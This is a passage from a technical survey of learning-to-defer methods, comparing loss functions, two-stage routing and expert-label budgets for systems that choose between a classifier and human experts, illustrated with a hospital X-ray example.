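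Suppose an image belongs to its most likely class with probability 0.7 and to the second most likely with probability 0.2, and the only expert always misclassifies such images. With a fee of β, the target share of class k is (η<sub>k</sub> + β)/(1 + Kβ), where K is the number of classes. Without a fee, the target shares of the two classes differ by 0.5. With a fee of 0.25, they differ by 0.14 for 10 classes, 0.019 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. A network trained on limited data can easily rank two classes this close in the wrong order.

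Narasimhan and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a small network as the predictor and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee from 0 towards 1, the predictor became much less accurate on its training images and spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes. They found similar underfitting when they extended the one-vs-all loss to include fees.

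Mozannar and Sontag used a tighter version of the loss that sets C separately for each image. With one expert, the smoothing then applies only to images that the expert gets wrong. The tighter version helps less as experts are added, because one wrong expert who charges a fee is enough to trigger the smoothing. If ten experts are each independently right on 80% of images, at least one is wrong on 89% of images.

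*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removes the smoothing for a single expert. When the expert is wrong, the new loss gives the extra weight only to the class the model currently scores highest. With 100 classes, a fee of 0.25 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the gap between the two classes above is 0.08 under the usual loss. Under the new loss it is 0.33, provided the model already ranks the best class first. The paper also proves that the new loss is still consistent.

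Narasimhan and colleagues instead train without the fee and add it to the expert's estimated error only when the system decides who answers. Their other remedy freezes the predictor and retrains only the deferral score on top of it, which is already a form of two-stage training.

### More experts flatten the targets

Underfitting can also occur when every expert is free. In the additive loss without fees, each action's target share is its probability of being right divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute the underfitting to that sum, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of experts, J.

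Suppose the best class has a probability of 0.7, the best expert is right 80% of the time and every further expert is right 60% of the time. The best decision is always to ask the best expert, but the targets shrink as the others join:

| Experts | Sum of accuracies | Target, best class | Target, best expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.389 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
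| 5 | 3.2 | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.008 |

The gap between the best and second-best classes shrinks by the same factor. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the right class harder for the model to identify.

This explanation is incomplete. The system acts on the order of the scores, and the difference between two scores depends only on the ratio of their shares. That ratio is 0.8 to 0.7 in every row of the table. Fees change such ratios (a fee of 0.25 turns 0.7 against 0.2 into 0.95 against 0.45), but extra experts do not. If extra experts do harm, part of the reason must therefore lie in how training proceeds.

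Montreuil and colleagues examined the gradient of the additive loss. If R experts are right about an image, the gradient for each action's score is (1 + R) times that action's share, minus 1 if the action is correct. In ordinary classification the factor is 1. If six of eight experts are right, the factor is 7, so the image gets seven times the normal weight. Once the true class holds more than a seventh of the total, training on the image lowers that class's score. Montreuil and colleagues argue that training therefore concentrates on easy images, where the experts agree, and neglects those where the choice between predicting and deferring is close.

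The actual training steps grow much less than sevenfold, because the shares shrink as actions are added. When Montreuil and colleagues measured trained linear models on artificial data, the average gradient length was 0.59 with one expert and 0.61 with 32. The largest curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step training can safely take, rose from 0.82 to 1.12. Its theoretical maximum when all 32 experts are right is 16.5.

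### The dog experts

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of extra experts on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. They simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds, with no overlap. Each expert was right on 88% of images of its five breeds (85% in the paper's opening illustration) and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The predictor was MobileNet-v2, a compact image network.

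Going from 4 to 20 experts adds specialists for another 80 breeds. If all classes are equally common, these specialists could reduce error by about one percentage point. System error instead rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the additive loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss.

Flattened targets are probably not the main problem. With the additive loss, the system deferred about 11% of images at both pool sizes, close to the 12% that show dogs. Each expert is right on at least 75% of dogs, so most of the additional errors probably came from images of other things. The experts only guess on those images, so the accuracies of even 20 experts sum to about 0.02, and the targets hardly flatten.

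The damage must have reached the other classes through the network that all the scores share. The weights in the loss suggest how, since dogs make up 12% of the images but account for about 35% of the total weight with 4 experts and 68% with 20. This supports Montreuil and colleagues' explanation better than Liu and colleagues', although neither group ran an experiment to distinguish between the two.

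Neither explanation fits the one-vs-all loss. Its targets do not shrink as experts are added, yet it had the largest rise in error. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that its class probabilities may be poor when there are many classes. That could have made it fragile on ImageNet, but it does not explain why adding experts increased its error.

### PiCCE: rewarding one correct expert

Liu and colleagues' remedy is PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert". On each training image it finds the experts who are right, picks the one with the highest score, j*, and ignores the rest:

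$$L=-\log p_y-\log p_{K+j^*}$$

If no expert is right, only the first term remains. An image's weight therefore never exceeds 2. In the example with 20 experts, if at least one is always right, the targets are 0.35 for the best class and 0.40 for the best expert, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.008.

Liu and colleagues first considered picking the highest-scoring expert whether right or wrong, similar to their 2024 remedy for fees. That loss jumps whenever the highest-scoring expert changes from one who is right about the image to one who is wrong, or the reverse. Choosing only among correct experts keeps the loss continuous. But PiCCE does not reduce the number of expert labels needed, since it requires knowing which of the J experts are right about each example.

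PiCCE stopped the decline on ImageNet. With the additive loss, its error fell from 42.1% with 4 experts to 41.3% with 20, an improvement close to the one point that the extra specialists could offer. With the one-vs-all loss, its error stayed near 42%.

Liu and colleagues also compared PiCCE with the additive loss on microscope images of mouse bone, which eight professional annotators had labelled in full. As the number of experts grew from two to eight, the error rose from 15.2% to 16.7% under the additive loss and fell from 15.2% to 13.4% under PiCCE. On slides of colon tissue, with two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones, the error rose under both methods, but less under PiCCE (from 1.2% to 2.0%) than under the additive loss (from 1.3% to 3.4%). These figures are averages over three runs, and the results tables include no measure of spread.

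Liu and colleagues proved that PiCCE is consistent if the pool of experts meets a condition. Adding the best expert to any group of other experts must raise the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding any rival would. A near-duplicate of the best expert can violate this condition. Suppose radiologist A is right on 80% of a set of images, and radiologist C is right on 79%, all of which A also gets right. Radiologist B is right on only 40%, but A gets half of those wrong. Adding A to C raises the chance that at least one is right from 79% to 80%, whereas adding B raises it to at least 99%. The theorem then doesn't guarantee consistency, though PiCCE may still work for such a pool because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

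Montreuil and colleagues found a problem that can arise even when the condition holds. PiCCE raises the winning expert's score and lowers all the others, including those of experts who were right. If a generalist with a share of 0.30 and a specialist with a share of 0.20 are both right, their gradients are −0.40 and +0.40, so training moves their scores further apart. An expert who scores higher early in training therefore gets the credit for every image that both read correctly.

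They built an artificial problem to show this. In a region containing 15% of the inputs, a specialist is right 75% of the time, and a generalist and the best possible classifier are each right 60% of the time. When the specialist is right, the generalist usually is too. Over five runs, PiCCE never chose the specialist there, while the one-vs-all loss chose it 99% of the time.

This result does not contradict the consistency theorem. With only two experts, the theorem's condition is that the specialist be more accurate, which is true here. But the PiCCE loss has two local minima in that region. The expert part of the loss can fall to 0.84 if the specialist leads, but only to 1.10 if the generalist leads. The theorem describes the lower minimum, while training settled in the higher one, where the generalist leads.

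### A separate head for each expert

Montreuil and colleagues propose to stop the classes and experts from competing for shares. Their model has a softmax over the K classes only, which gives probabilities p<sub>k</sub>. Each expert gets a separate score s<sub>j</sub>, which a sigmoid function turns into an estimated accuracy u<sub>j</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s<sub>j</sub></sup>). These output parts of a network are called heads. The loss is

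$$L=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Bigr)$$

where λ sets the total weight of the expert questions. The system defers to the expert with the highest u<sub>j</sub> if that is above the highest p<sub>k</sub>. At the minimum of the loss, p<sub>k</sub> equals η<sub>k</sub> and u<sub>j</sub> equals a<sub>j</sub>, regardless of J. A fee needs no constant C either, because the hospital can subtract it from u<sub>j</sub> when it makes the decision.

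The gradient for an expert's score is (λ/J)(u<sub>j</sub> − 1) when the expert is right and (λ/J)u<sub>j</sub> when the expert is wrong. Training therefore raises every correct expert's score, whatever the other experts answered. Each expert's term also doesn't depend on the other experts' labels, which is useful when some of those labels are missing.

The design has a precedent. For one expert without a fee, and with λ = 1, the formula is the same as the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022 to obtain estimates for their fee correction. The newer work extends it to several experts and adds a guarantee:

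$$\text{deferral gap}\;\le\;\max\Bigl\{2\sqrt2,\;\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Bigr\}\,\sqrt{\text{surrogate gap}}$$

The constant does not grow with J if λ/J, the weight per expert, stays fixed. If that weight is at least 1/4, the constant is 2√2, or about 2.83. If λ stays at 1 while the pool grows to 32 experts, the constant rises to 8.

Even when the weight per expert, λ/J, is fixed, the guarantee usually weakens with more experts, because the surrogate gap is a weighted sum of all the heads' estimation errors. Suppose λ/J is 1/2 and each head, including the predictor's, has an error of 0.01 before weighting. With two experts, the surrogate gap is 0.02 and the bound is 0.40. With 32 experts, the gap is 0.17 and the bound is 1.17, which is too large to guarantee anything.

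A drawback of the separation is that the predictor's part of the loss is now ordinary classification, which does not train the predictor to leave hard images to the experts. The heads may still share the layers below them, which is the main remaining difference from training the predictor first.

### Tests of the separate heads

Montreuil and colleagues tested their loss on three real datasets. On CIFAR-10, they simulated 8, 16 or 32 experts with nearly the same skill. The best expert was right on 70% of images, the next on 69%, and so on. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were too.

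| Method | System accuracy with 8, 16, 32 experts | Predictor's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 91.8%, 91.9%, 91.9% | 90.9%, 90.9%, 90.8% |
| Classifier that never defers | 91.0%, 91.1%, 90.8% | the same |
| One-vs-all | 90.1%, 89.0%, 88.0% | 87.5%, 85.9%, 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8%, 86.0%, 85.9% | 88.8%, 89.5%, 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0%, 82.7%, 78.3% | 83.1%, 77.2%, 68.0% |
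| Additive | 81.5%, 79.0%, 71.2% | 90.2%, 89.5%, 87.2% |

Only the separate heads beat the classifier that never defers. The model trained with the additive loss failed mostly because it deferred too often. With 32 experts, its predictor was still right on 87% of images but answered only 31% of them.

The test provides little evidence about choosing between experts, however, because each expert's accuracy was the same on every image. The best policy was therefore Chow's rule, which here means deferring to the strongest expert whenever the predictor's confidence is below 70%. The figures also come from validation data, and the researchers used a validation split to choose when to stop training and, for their own loss, the value of λ/J.

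CIFAR-10H adds the answers of human annotators to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only the heads. With 5, 10 and 20 annotators, the separate heads reached 96.0%, 95.8% and 96.1%, and PiCCE reached 95.4%, 95.7% and 95.3%. The separate heads' lead is small relative to the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points. All the deferral methods beat the classifier alone, which reached 89%, but so did always deferring, which reached about 95%. The researchers had to fill in the answers that annotators had not given, which is 98% of the answers for someone who labelled 200 of the 10,000 images. They set λ itself to 1/2 in this test, so the constant in the guarantee did grow with J, to 8.9 with 20 annotators.

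On Covertype, a table of terrain measurements for predicting one of seven types of forest cover, the experts were five pretrained models. The separate heads reached a system accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone and 90.8% for PiCCE. But their predictor was right on 94.1% of cases when it answered all of them, so deferral lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain over the separately trained classifier came entirely from a better predictor, perhaps because learning to answer the expert questions improved the shared layers.

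### Where the two papers disagree

Liu and colleagues conclude that PiCCE resolves the underfitting, while Montreuil and colleagues conclude that it replaces one fault with another. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. On CIFAR-10, PiCCE's accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 experts, which is the stability that Liu and colleagues report, but it was five points below that of a classifier that never defers. Liu and colleagues compared only jointly trained methods, so their experiments can show that PiCCE beats the losses it modifies and is more stable as the pool grows, but not that deferring was worthwhile.

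Montreuil and colleagues' artificial problem shows that PiCCE can suppress a useful specialist, but not that this is why PiCCE did badly on CIFAR-10. With eight experts, always choosing the worst instead of the best would lose 7 points on the 38% of images that PiCCE deferred, or 2.7 points overall, which is about half of the shortfall.

The tests of the separate heads used at most 16 classes, while the failures on ImageNet involved 1,000 classes and experts whose skills varied from image to image. The separate heads make the same yes-or-no predictions about the experts as the one-vs-all loss, which did worst on ImageNet. Using a softmax for the classes instead of one-vs-all might be enough to prevent the failure, but nobody has yet reported testing this.

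Some of the comparisons may also depend on tuning. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2025 loss divided the work well in their own test on CIFAR-10, but it deferred every case on all three datasets in Montreuil and colleagues' tests. The experts were different, so both results may be right, but a ranking of losses from one set of experiments may not hold for another pool of experts. The evidence for separate heads makes them a sensible first choice for a large pool of similar experts, but it is still limited for many classes and real specialists.

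### Checking a trained system

The simplest check, which requires no expert labels, is to train the same network as an ordinary classifier on the same data and compare its accuracy with the predictor's on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, this would have revealed the problem with the asymmetric softmax, whose predictor scored 68% against the ordinary classifier's 91%. A lower score is not always a fault, because a small predictor may do well to give up on images that an expert handles. A second comparison should therefore use only the images that the system keeps for the predictor. If the ordinary classifier is more accurate there too, joint training has damaged the predictor. Low accuracy on the training images suggests underfitting rather than a shortage of data.

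The additive loss showed that a system can perform badly even when its predictor is good. The hospital should therefore also compare the finished system with the system's predictor answering every case, which requires one expert label for each deferred image in the held-out set. If there are fees, the comparison should use average cost instead of accuracy. On Covertype, this comparison would have shown that switching deferral off was better, even for the separate heads.

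Retraining can help find the cause. If the predictor recovers when the fees are set to zero, the cause is probably label smoothing. To test whether the number of experts matters, the hospital can add copies of an existing expert, which requires no new expert labels and leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged. If accuracy falls as copies are added, by more than it varies between repeated runs, the loss does not work properly with a pool that large.

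A neglected specialist is harder to detect, because the neglect barely changes the overall figures when the specialist's cases are rare. In the artificial problem, PiCCE never consulted the specialist and lost only about three points of system accuracy as a result. Detecting this fault requires held-out cases from the specialist's field, with answers from both the specialist and whichever expert the system prefers.

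## Two-stage training: fixing the predictor before learning when to defer

Two-stage training first trains an ordinary classifier as the predictor, then freezes it and trains a router to choose between the predictor and the experts. Adding an expert cannot damage the predictor, because the predictor is fully trained before any expert's answer comes in. But the predictor also learns nothing about the experts, so it may become good at cases they already handle and stay poor at the ones they don't.

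### How the two stages work

The first stage requires only examples and their true classes. In the hospital example, this means training a network with K outputs on the X-rays, usually with the logistic loss. A hospital that already has a suitable classifier can skip this stage.

Stage two treats the predictor as one more expert, who happens to be free. DeSalvo and colleagues even count it among the experts, so "three experts" in their setting can mean a predictor and two doctors. The hospital knows the true classes, so it can check at no cost whether the predictor is right on each example. The router has a score s<sub>0</sub> for the predictor and scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>J</sub> for the experts, and a softmax turns them into shares q<sub>0</sub> to q<sub>J</sub>. Without fees, the loss is

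$$L=-\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log q_0-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log q_j$$

This is the logistic version of a family of losses from *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023), designed for a predictor that is already trained. The loss has a term for each correct choice. On image 4 of the hospital's table, the generalist was right and the radiologist was wrong. If the predictor is also right, the loss is lowest when the predictor and the generalist each have a share of one half.

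Let b(x) be the probability that the frozen predictor is right about an image like x. Averaged over such images, the loss is smallest when

$$q_0=\frac{b}{b+\sum_i a_i},\qquad q_j=\frac{a_j}{b+\sum_i a_i}$$

For the image that the predictor gets right with probability 0.70, the generalist with probability 0.85 and the radiologist with probability 0.95, the targets are 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38. The radiologist has the highest target, which is correct if consulting the experts is free.

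Fees can be included through the same constant C as in single-stage training. Each option's −log q is then weighted by C minus that option's cost. (The 2023 formula uses 1 instead of C, and its theory assumes that no cost is above 1.) With the hospital's fees of 0.10 and 0.25, the average weights are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.95, so the generalist has a target of 0.345 and the other two options have 0.328 each. These numbers do not depend on K. Unlike in single-stage training, the classes do not compete with the experts for shares, so fees cannot make the classes harder to tell apart.

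Overlap between experts still affects the router. If R of the J + 1 options are right about an image, that image influences the router's scores with R times the normal weight. The calculation is the same one Montreuil and colleagues made for the additive loss. A large pool can therefore produce a poor router, even though the predictor does not get worse.

Stage two changes only the J expert scores. Mao and colleagues offer two choices for s<sub>0</sub>: the predictor's highest class score, or zero. In principle, fixing one score doesn't limit the router, because the shares depend only on differences between scores. The highest class score carries some information about the predictor's confidence. But adding 5 to all K class scores raises s<sub>0</sub> by 5 without changing the predictor's probabilities, and the router would then have to learn to offset the increase, which is unnecessary if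 s<sub>0</sub> is fixed at zero.

Stage two should also use examples that stage one did not. Suppose the predictor has memorised its training images and is right on 99% of them but only 70% of new ones. A router trained on the memorised images would rarely defer to a doctor who is right 85% of the time.

### When the pool of experts changes

The predictor survives any change in the pool, since it never depended on the experts. Much of the router can survive too. At the minimum of the loss without fees, the target shares above give

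$$s_j-s_0=\log\frac{a_j(x)}{b(x)}$$

No other expert appears in this formula. For the image above, the generalist's score should be 0.19 above the predictor's, and the radiologist's should be 0.31 above it. If the radiologist leaves, the hospital can delete the radiologist's score, and the generalist still correctly scores above the predictor. If a third doctor joins, the hospital has to buy that doctor's labels on the training examples, but it can train one new score and keep the others unchanged. In practice, the scores often come from shared layers of limited size. Retraining the whole router may then work better, and it needs no further labels from the existing doctors.

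A new fee changes the weights in the loss, so the hospital has to retrain the router, but it can reuse the labels it has already bought. The same is true if the hospital replaces the predictor, because it can work out for itself where the new predictor is right.

Single-stage training can also reuse old labels. But it usually scores classes and experts with one network, so each change to the expert pool means retraining the predictor and checking again that it has not become worse.

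### What the theory guarantees

Let u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> be the surrogate gaps of the two stages, meaning how far each stage's loss is from its lowest achievable value. If both stages use the logistic loss, the bound in Mao's thesis is

$$\text{deferral gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{2u_1}+\frac{\sqrt2\,\bigl(1+\sum_j\overline{w}_j\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\underline{w}_j}}\,\sqrt{u_2}$$

where w̲<sub>j</sub> and w̄<sub>j</sub> are the smallest and largest possible values of one minus expert j's cost. The proof splits the deferral gap in two. One part is how much the predictor falls short of the best predictor, and the other is how much the router falls short of the best router for that predictor.

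The bound is infinite in the most common case, where an expert's cost is simply the expert's error. The smallest value of one minus the cost is then 0, which makes the denominator 0. The flaw is in the constant, not in the loss. The total weight of the options on any image is at most J + 1, and keeping that total inside the square root gives √(2(J + 1)u<sub>2</sub>) for the router's part of the bound. With two experts and a surrogate gap of 0.01, that is about 0.24.

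More importantly, the bound in this form assumes that the chosen family of predictors contains one as good as the best possible classifier. For a weaker family, the full theorem has an extra term that may stay above zero no matter how well both stages are trained.

In the experiments, the predictor and the router were each a ResNet-4, a very small image network, and the experts were larger ResNets. The figures are averages over three runs.

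| Images | Fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 70.6% | 72.6% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| SVHN | none | 91.1% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.2% |

Accuracy rises with each added expert, but consultation fees remove most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 with three fee-charging experts, the gain over the predictor alone is 1.9 points. If each consultation carries a fee of 0.30 or more, that gain would offset the fees for deferring at most about 6% of images.

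The corresponding single-stage systems without fees were 0.7 to 1.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that joint training is better, because the results come from separate experiments with different surrogate losses.

### Costs that depend on errors

The 2023 work also proved realizable consistency, but only when each expert has a constant cost. This result is very limited, because if that constant is positive, every deferral adds to the loss, so the result applies only to problems that the predictor can solve alone. In 2025, Mao and colleagues set out to extend it to costs based on the experts' errors.

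With one expert, the 2023 loss has a clear weakness. When the predictor and the expert are both right, it pulls their shares towards a tie, although either choice would do. A router of limited flexibility may then get other images wrong in order to produce these ties. The 2025 loss uses the costs themselves as weights. With c<sub>0</sub> for the cost of the predictor's answer and c<sub>1</sub> for the expert's, it is

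$$L=c_0\log\bigl(1+e^{s_0-s_1}\bigr)+c_1\log\bigl(1+e^{s_1-s_0}\bigr)$$

If the predictor and the expert are both right, the loss is zero whatever the scores, so the image does not affect training. If only the expert is right, the loss falls as s<sub>1</sub> rises above s<sub>0</sub>. Mao and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent and realizable-consistent, so it is an improvement for a single expert.

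The extension to several experts is much narrower. There, the weight on each option's −log q is the sum of the other options' costs, minus J − 1. Take a predictor and two doctors, without fees:

| Who is right | Weight of each correct option | Weight of each wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1 |
| One of the three | 1 | 0 |
| Two of the three | 0 | −1 |
| All three | −1 | – |

Negative weights let the logistic loss fall without limit. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore assumes that at most one option is right on any example. The hospital's table violates this assumption because both doctors read image 1 correctly.

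The assumption also removes most of the difference between the 2025 and 2023 losses. When exactly one option is right, both losses reduce to −log q for that option. They differ only on examples where every option is wrong, and a problem with an error-free solution has no such examples. So with two or more experts, the 2025 loss gives the same weights as the 2023 loss on every problem the theorem covers.

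Mao and colleagues compared the 2025 loss with the older one using three simulated experts who divided the classes between them, so that exactly one was right on each image. Over five runs, the 2025 loss led by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 (93.3% against 92.9%), 0.7 on CIFAR-100, 0.2 on SVHN and 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The two formulas weight these examples identically, so the lead must come from something else, perhaps a difference in how the scores were set up. Mao and colleagues claim only that the new loss matches the old one on such data.

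When experts overlap, the mean absolute error version of the 2023 loss seems better suited to obtaining an error-free system. The argument for this loss in single-stage training multiplies an error-free model's scores by a large number. If s<sub>0</sub> is zero, the same argument works for the router, however many options are right. The loss is still harder to minimise than the logistic one.

The 2025 work also proves a tighter bound for both designs when near-ties are rare, meaning that few images have two options with almost the same cost. The usual bounds contain a square root because they cover the worst case, in which near-ties are common. As near-ties become rarer, the exponent rises from 1/2 towards 1. Ignoring constants, a surrogate gap of 0.0001 then limits the deferral gap to a value between 0.01 and 0.0001. The improvement may be small for a hospital whose doctors have similar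 skills and prices.

### What a frozen predictor can lose

Suppose a hospital's cases fall into three groups, A, B and C, with two possible classes in each. The predictor can learn C and only one of A and B, and it guesses on the other. The only expert is always right on A, is right half the time on B, and charges nothing.

| | Share of cases | Expert | Predictor that learned A and C | Predictor that learned B and C |
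|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Group B | 35% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Group C | 20% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Predictor alone | | | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| With the best router | | | 82.5% | **100%** |

Stage one trains the predictor only for its own accuracy, so the predictor learns A and C. Stage two then can't improve the system, because the predictor and the expert are each right half the time on group B, and the expert only repeats what the predictor can already do on A. The system stays at 82.5% however much data the router gets. Joint training can produce a predictor that is five points less accurate alone, because the expert covers all the cases it gives up.

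The loss occurs because stage one learns group A, which the expert already handles. If A held 35% of cases and B 45%, stage one would learn B and C instead, and the two-stage system would also reach 100%. Adding a second expert who was always right on B would have the same effect, so two-stage training is safer when the experts have different strengths.

Deferral fees also narrow the gap. The joint system defers 45% of its cases, so a fee of 0.25 per deferral would add about 0.11 to its average loss per case. The two-stage system incurs no fees, but its errors give it an average loss of 0.175 per case. If the fee were above about 0.39, the joint system would do no better than the two-stage one.

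### How large the gap can be

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound this gap in terms of the complexity of the models. They consider two classes, one expert and no fee, and assume that both designs find their best solutions with unlimited data. Their measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of models can assign every possible combination of two labels. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. With d<sub>H</sub> for the predictor's family and d<sub>R</sub> for the router's, the theorem is

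$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}$$

Δ is the gap on the worst possible data, for the most favourable pair of families with those dimensions.

An example with cases at the four corners of a square shows where the lower bound comes from. Opposite corners belong to the same class, and each corner has about a quarter of the cases, with very slightly fewer at the fourth. A straight line can classify any three corners correctly, but not all four. The expert is right on the first corner and wrong on the fourth. Stage one picks a line that misclassifies the fourth corner, because it has the fewest cases. The expert is wrong there too, so the system's error is almost 25%, or 1/(3 + 1). Joint training picks a line that misclassifies the first corner and defers those cases to the expert, so the system makes no errors.

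Charusaie and colleagues state the lower bound for every pair of families, which is too strong. Their proof needs a set of d<sub>H</sub> + 1 points where the predictor can fit any d<sub>H</sub> of them but not all. Lines have such a set, but some families do not. One example is the family of predictors that can label 1,000 particular inputs freely but must give every other input one fixed class. Its VC dimension is 1,000, but the predictor never has to get one input wrong to get another right, so training in two stages loses nothing.

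The upper bound is also narrower than it looks, because its proof uses a specially chosen pair of families. In these, the predictor can assign class 1 to at most d<sub>H</sub> inputs and the router can defer at most d<sub>R</sub>. Deferring therefore frees at most d<sub>R</sub> of the predictor's d<sub>H</sub> class 1 assignments for other inputs. The least valuable d<sub>R</sub> assignments account for at most a fraction d<sub>R</sub>/d<sub>H</sub> of the benefit, so staging can lose at most that fraction. With d<sub>H</sub> = 1,000 and d<sub>R</sub> = 10, the limit is 1%.

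A large network has a huge d<sub>H</sub>, but the theorem does not show that staging is harmless for it, because a real network is not the family in the proof. In the three-group example, if the predictor could also fit a million more inputs outside A and B, its VC dimension would be enormous, but staging would still lose 17.5 points.

The effect of fixing the predictor first depends on whether it has to do worse on some images to do better on others. The best possible classifier gives the most probable class on every image, so it is also the best classifier on whatever subset the router keeps. Charusaie and colleagues prove that if the predictor's family contains this classifier, some router makes it as good as the best joint system. Large predictors are safer to freeze the closer they come to this classifier, but size alone does not ensure that they come close, particularly with little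 training data. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with 2,000 training images, the staged method, a separately trained pair of networks, was nearly eight points behind the single network.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, using the same simulated expert as Mozannar and Sontag, Charusaie and colleagues compared joint training with training the two networks separately, a method they credit to Raghu and colleagues (2019). Joint training's lead in accuracy shrank as they enlarged the classifier while keeping the router the same size.

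Two-stage training can do better even when the predictor has little to complement. Mao compared the two designs on rejection at a fixed cost, which is equivalent to deferring to an expert who is equally accurate on every input. The two-stage method had a lower average loss than the best single-stage method on all three datasets: 0.94% versus 1.61% on SVHN, 3.31% versus 3.62% on CIFAR-10, and 9.23% versus 10.40% on CIFAR-100. Mao points out that the two-stage method can use the logistic loss, which is easier to minimise than the mean absolute error used in one of the single-stage alternatives.

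### Choosing between the designs

If the hospital cannot change the predictor's weights, it has to use two-stage training. This is usually the case with a commercial model, to which the hospital can only send inputs. Stage two needs the model's answers on the training examples and, if s<sub>0</sub> is zero, nothing else from it. Mao and colleagues recommend two-stage training for large language models because it requires no change to the models or to the way their developers trained them. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) uses a set of fixed pretrained models and trains only a router.

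Even when the weights are available, retraining may be too expensive. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives that expense as the main reason to study the two-stage setting, which it calls post-hoc. A hospital whose doctors change every few months would face the expense repeatedly, because it would have to retrain and recheck a jointly trained predictor each time, whereas a two-stage system needs only a new router.

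If retraining is practical, the choice between joint and two-stage training should depend on the predictor's capacity. Joint training is most attractive when the predictor is small, such as one that must run on a portable scanner, and the experts are much better at some cases than at others. It offers little benefit when the predictor is strong or the experts' skill hardly varies, and it risks underfitting as more experts are added.

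A hospital with a full table of expert labels can test whether its predictor is using capacity on cases the experts could handle. It trains a second copy of the predictor only on examples the experts mostly get wrong, trains a router for that copy, and compares the two systems on held-out cases. In the three-group example, the copy would learn B instead of A, and accuracy would rise from 82.5% to 100%. A clear improvement means the original predictor was using capacity this way, so joint training is worth trying. If there is no improvement, the predictor may have had capacity to spare, but the copy may also have done worse because it had fewer training examples. The test requires two extra training runs and no new expert labels.

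Single-stage training needs all J expert answers for every example, while two-stage training needs them only for the router's examples. Charusaie and colleagues analyze the case where the predictor's family contains the best possible classifier. In their error bound for joint training, the term for learning the predictor shrinks with the number of examples that have expert labels. For staged training, it shrinks with the number of examples used in stage one, which need only true classes. This advantage disappears when every expert has labeled every example, because both designs can then use all the examples. But a hospital with 10,000 X-rays and two doctors could train its predictor on 8,000 X-rays and its router on the other 2,000. It would then need 4,000 readings from the doctors, instead of the 20,000 needed for single-stage training on all the X-rays.

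## What a limited supply of expert labels changes

Collecting answers from all five experts on 10,000 training examples takes 50,000 queries. Training the router on only 2,000 examples, with all five answers for each, reduces this to 10,000 queries. The same number of queries could instead collect one expert's answer on each of the 10,000 examples. DeSalvo and colleagues keep all the examples and query one expert or none about each.

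Either way, each expert supplies about 2,000 labels. Complete rows make two experts easier to compare, because both have read the same images. Suppose the radiologist is right on 95% of images, including all of the 85% that the generalist gets right. The estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if they read the same 2,000 images, and 0.9 if they read different ones. But asking one expert per row covers five times as many images and lets the hospital choose whom to ask about each. However, every row is then missing labels, and most of the losses described so far no longer work correctly if training simply skips them.

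### A limit on queries and a limit on money

A limit of 4,000 queries fixes the total cost only if every label has the same price. Suppose the hospital pays €10 for a generalist's reading and €40 for a radiologist's. Then 4,000 readings cost between €40,000 and €160,000, depending on who does them. With €100,000, the hospital could buy 2,000 readings from each doctor.

The hospital can do slightly better than splitting the money evenly. If the two doctors' results are equally variable, a standard rule from survey sampling is to buy labels from each in inverse proportion to the square root of the price per label. The hospital would then buy about 3,330 readings from the generalist and 1,670 from the radiologist, which lowers the combined variance of the two accuracy estimates by 10% compared with an even split. If one expert's labels cost a hundred times as much as the other's, as could happen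 with a specialist and a language model, the reduction is 40%.

DeSalvo and colleagues count queries and treat all experts alike in their analysis. In their usage, querying an expert's cost means finding out the loss the expert would incur on an example, not the price of the label. The fee is known in advance, so a query only has to reveal whether the expert is right.

### How missing labels distort two-stage training

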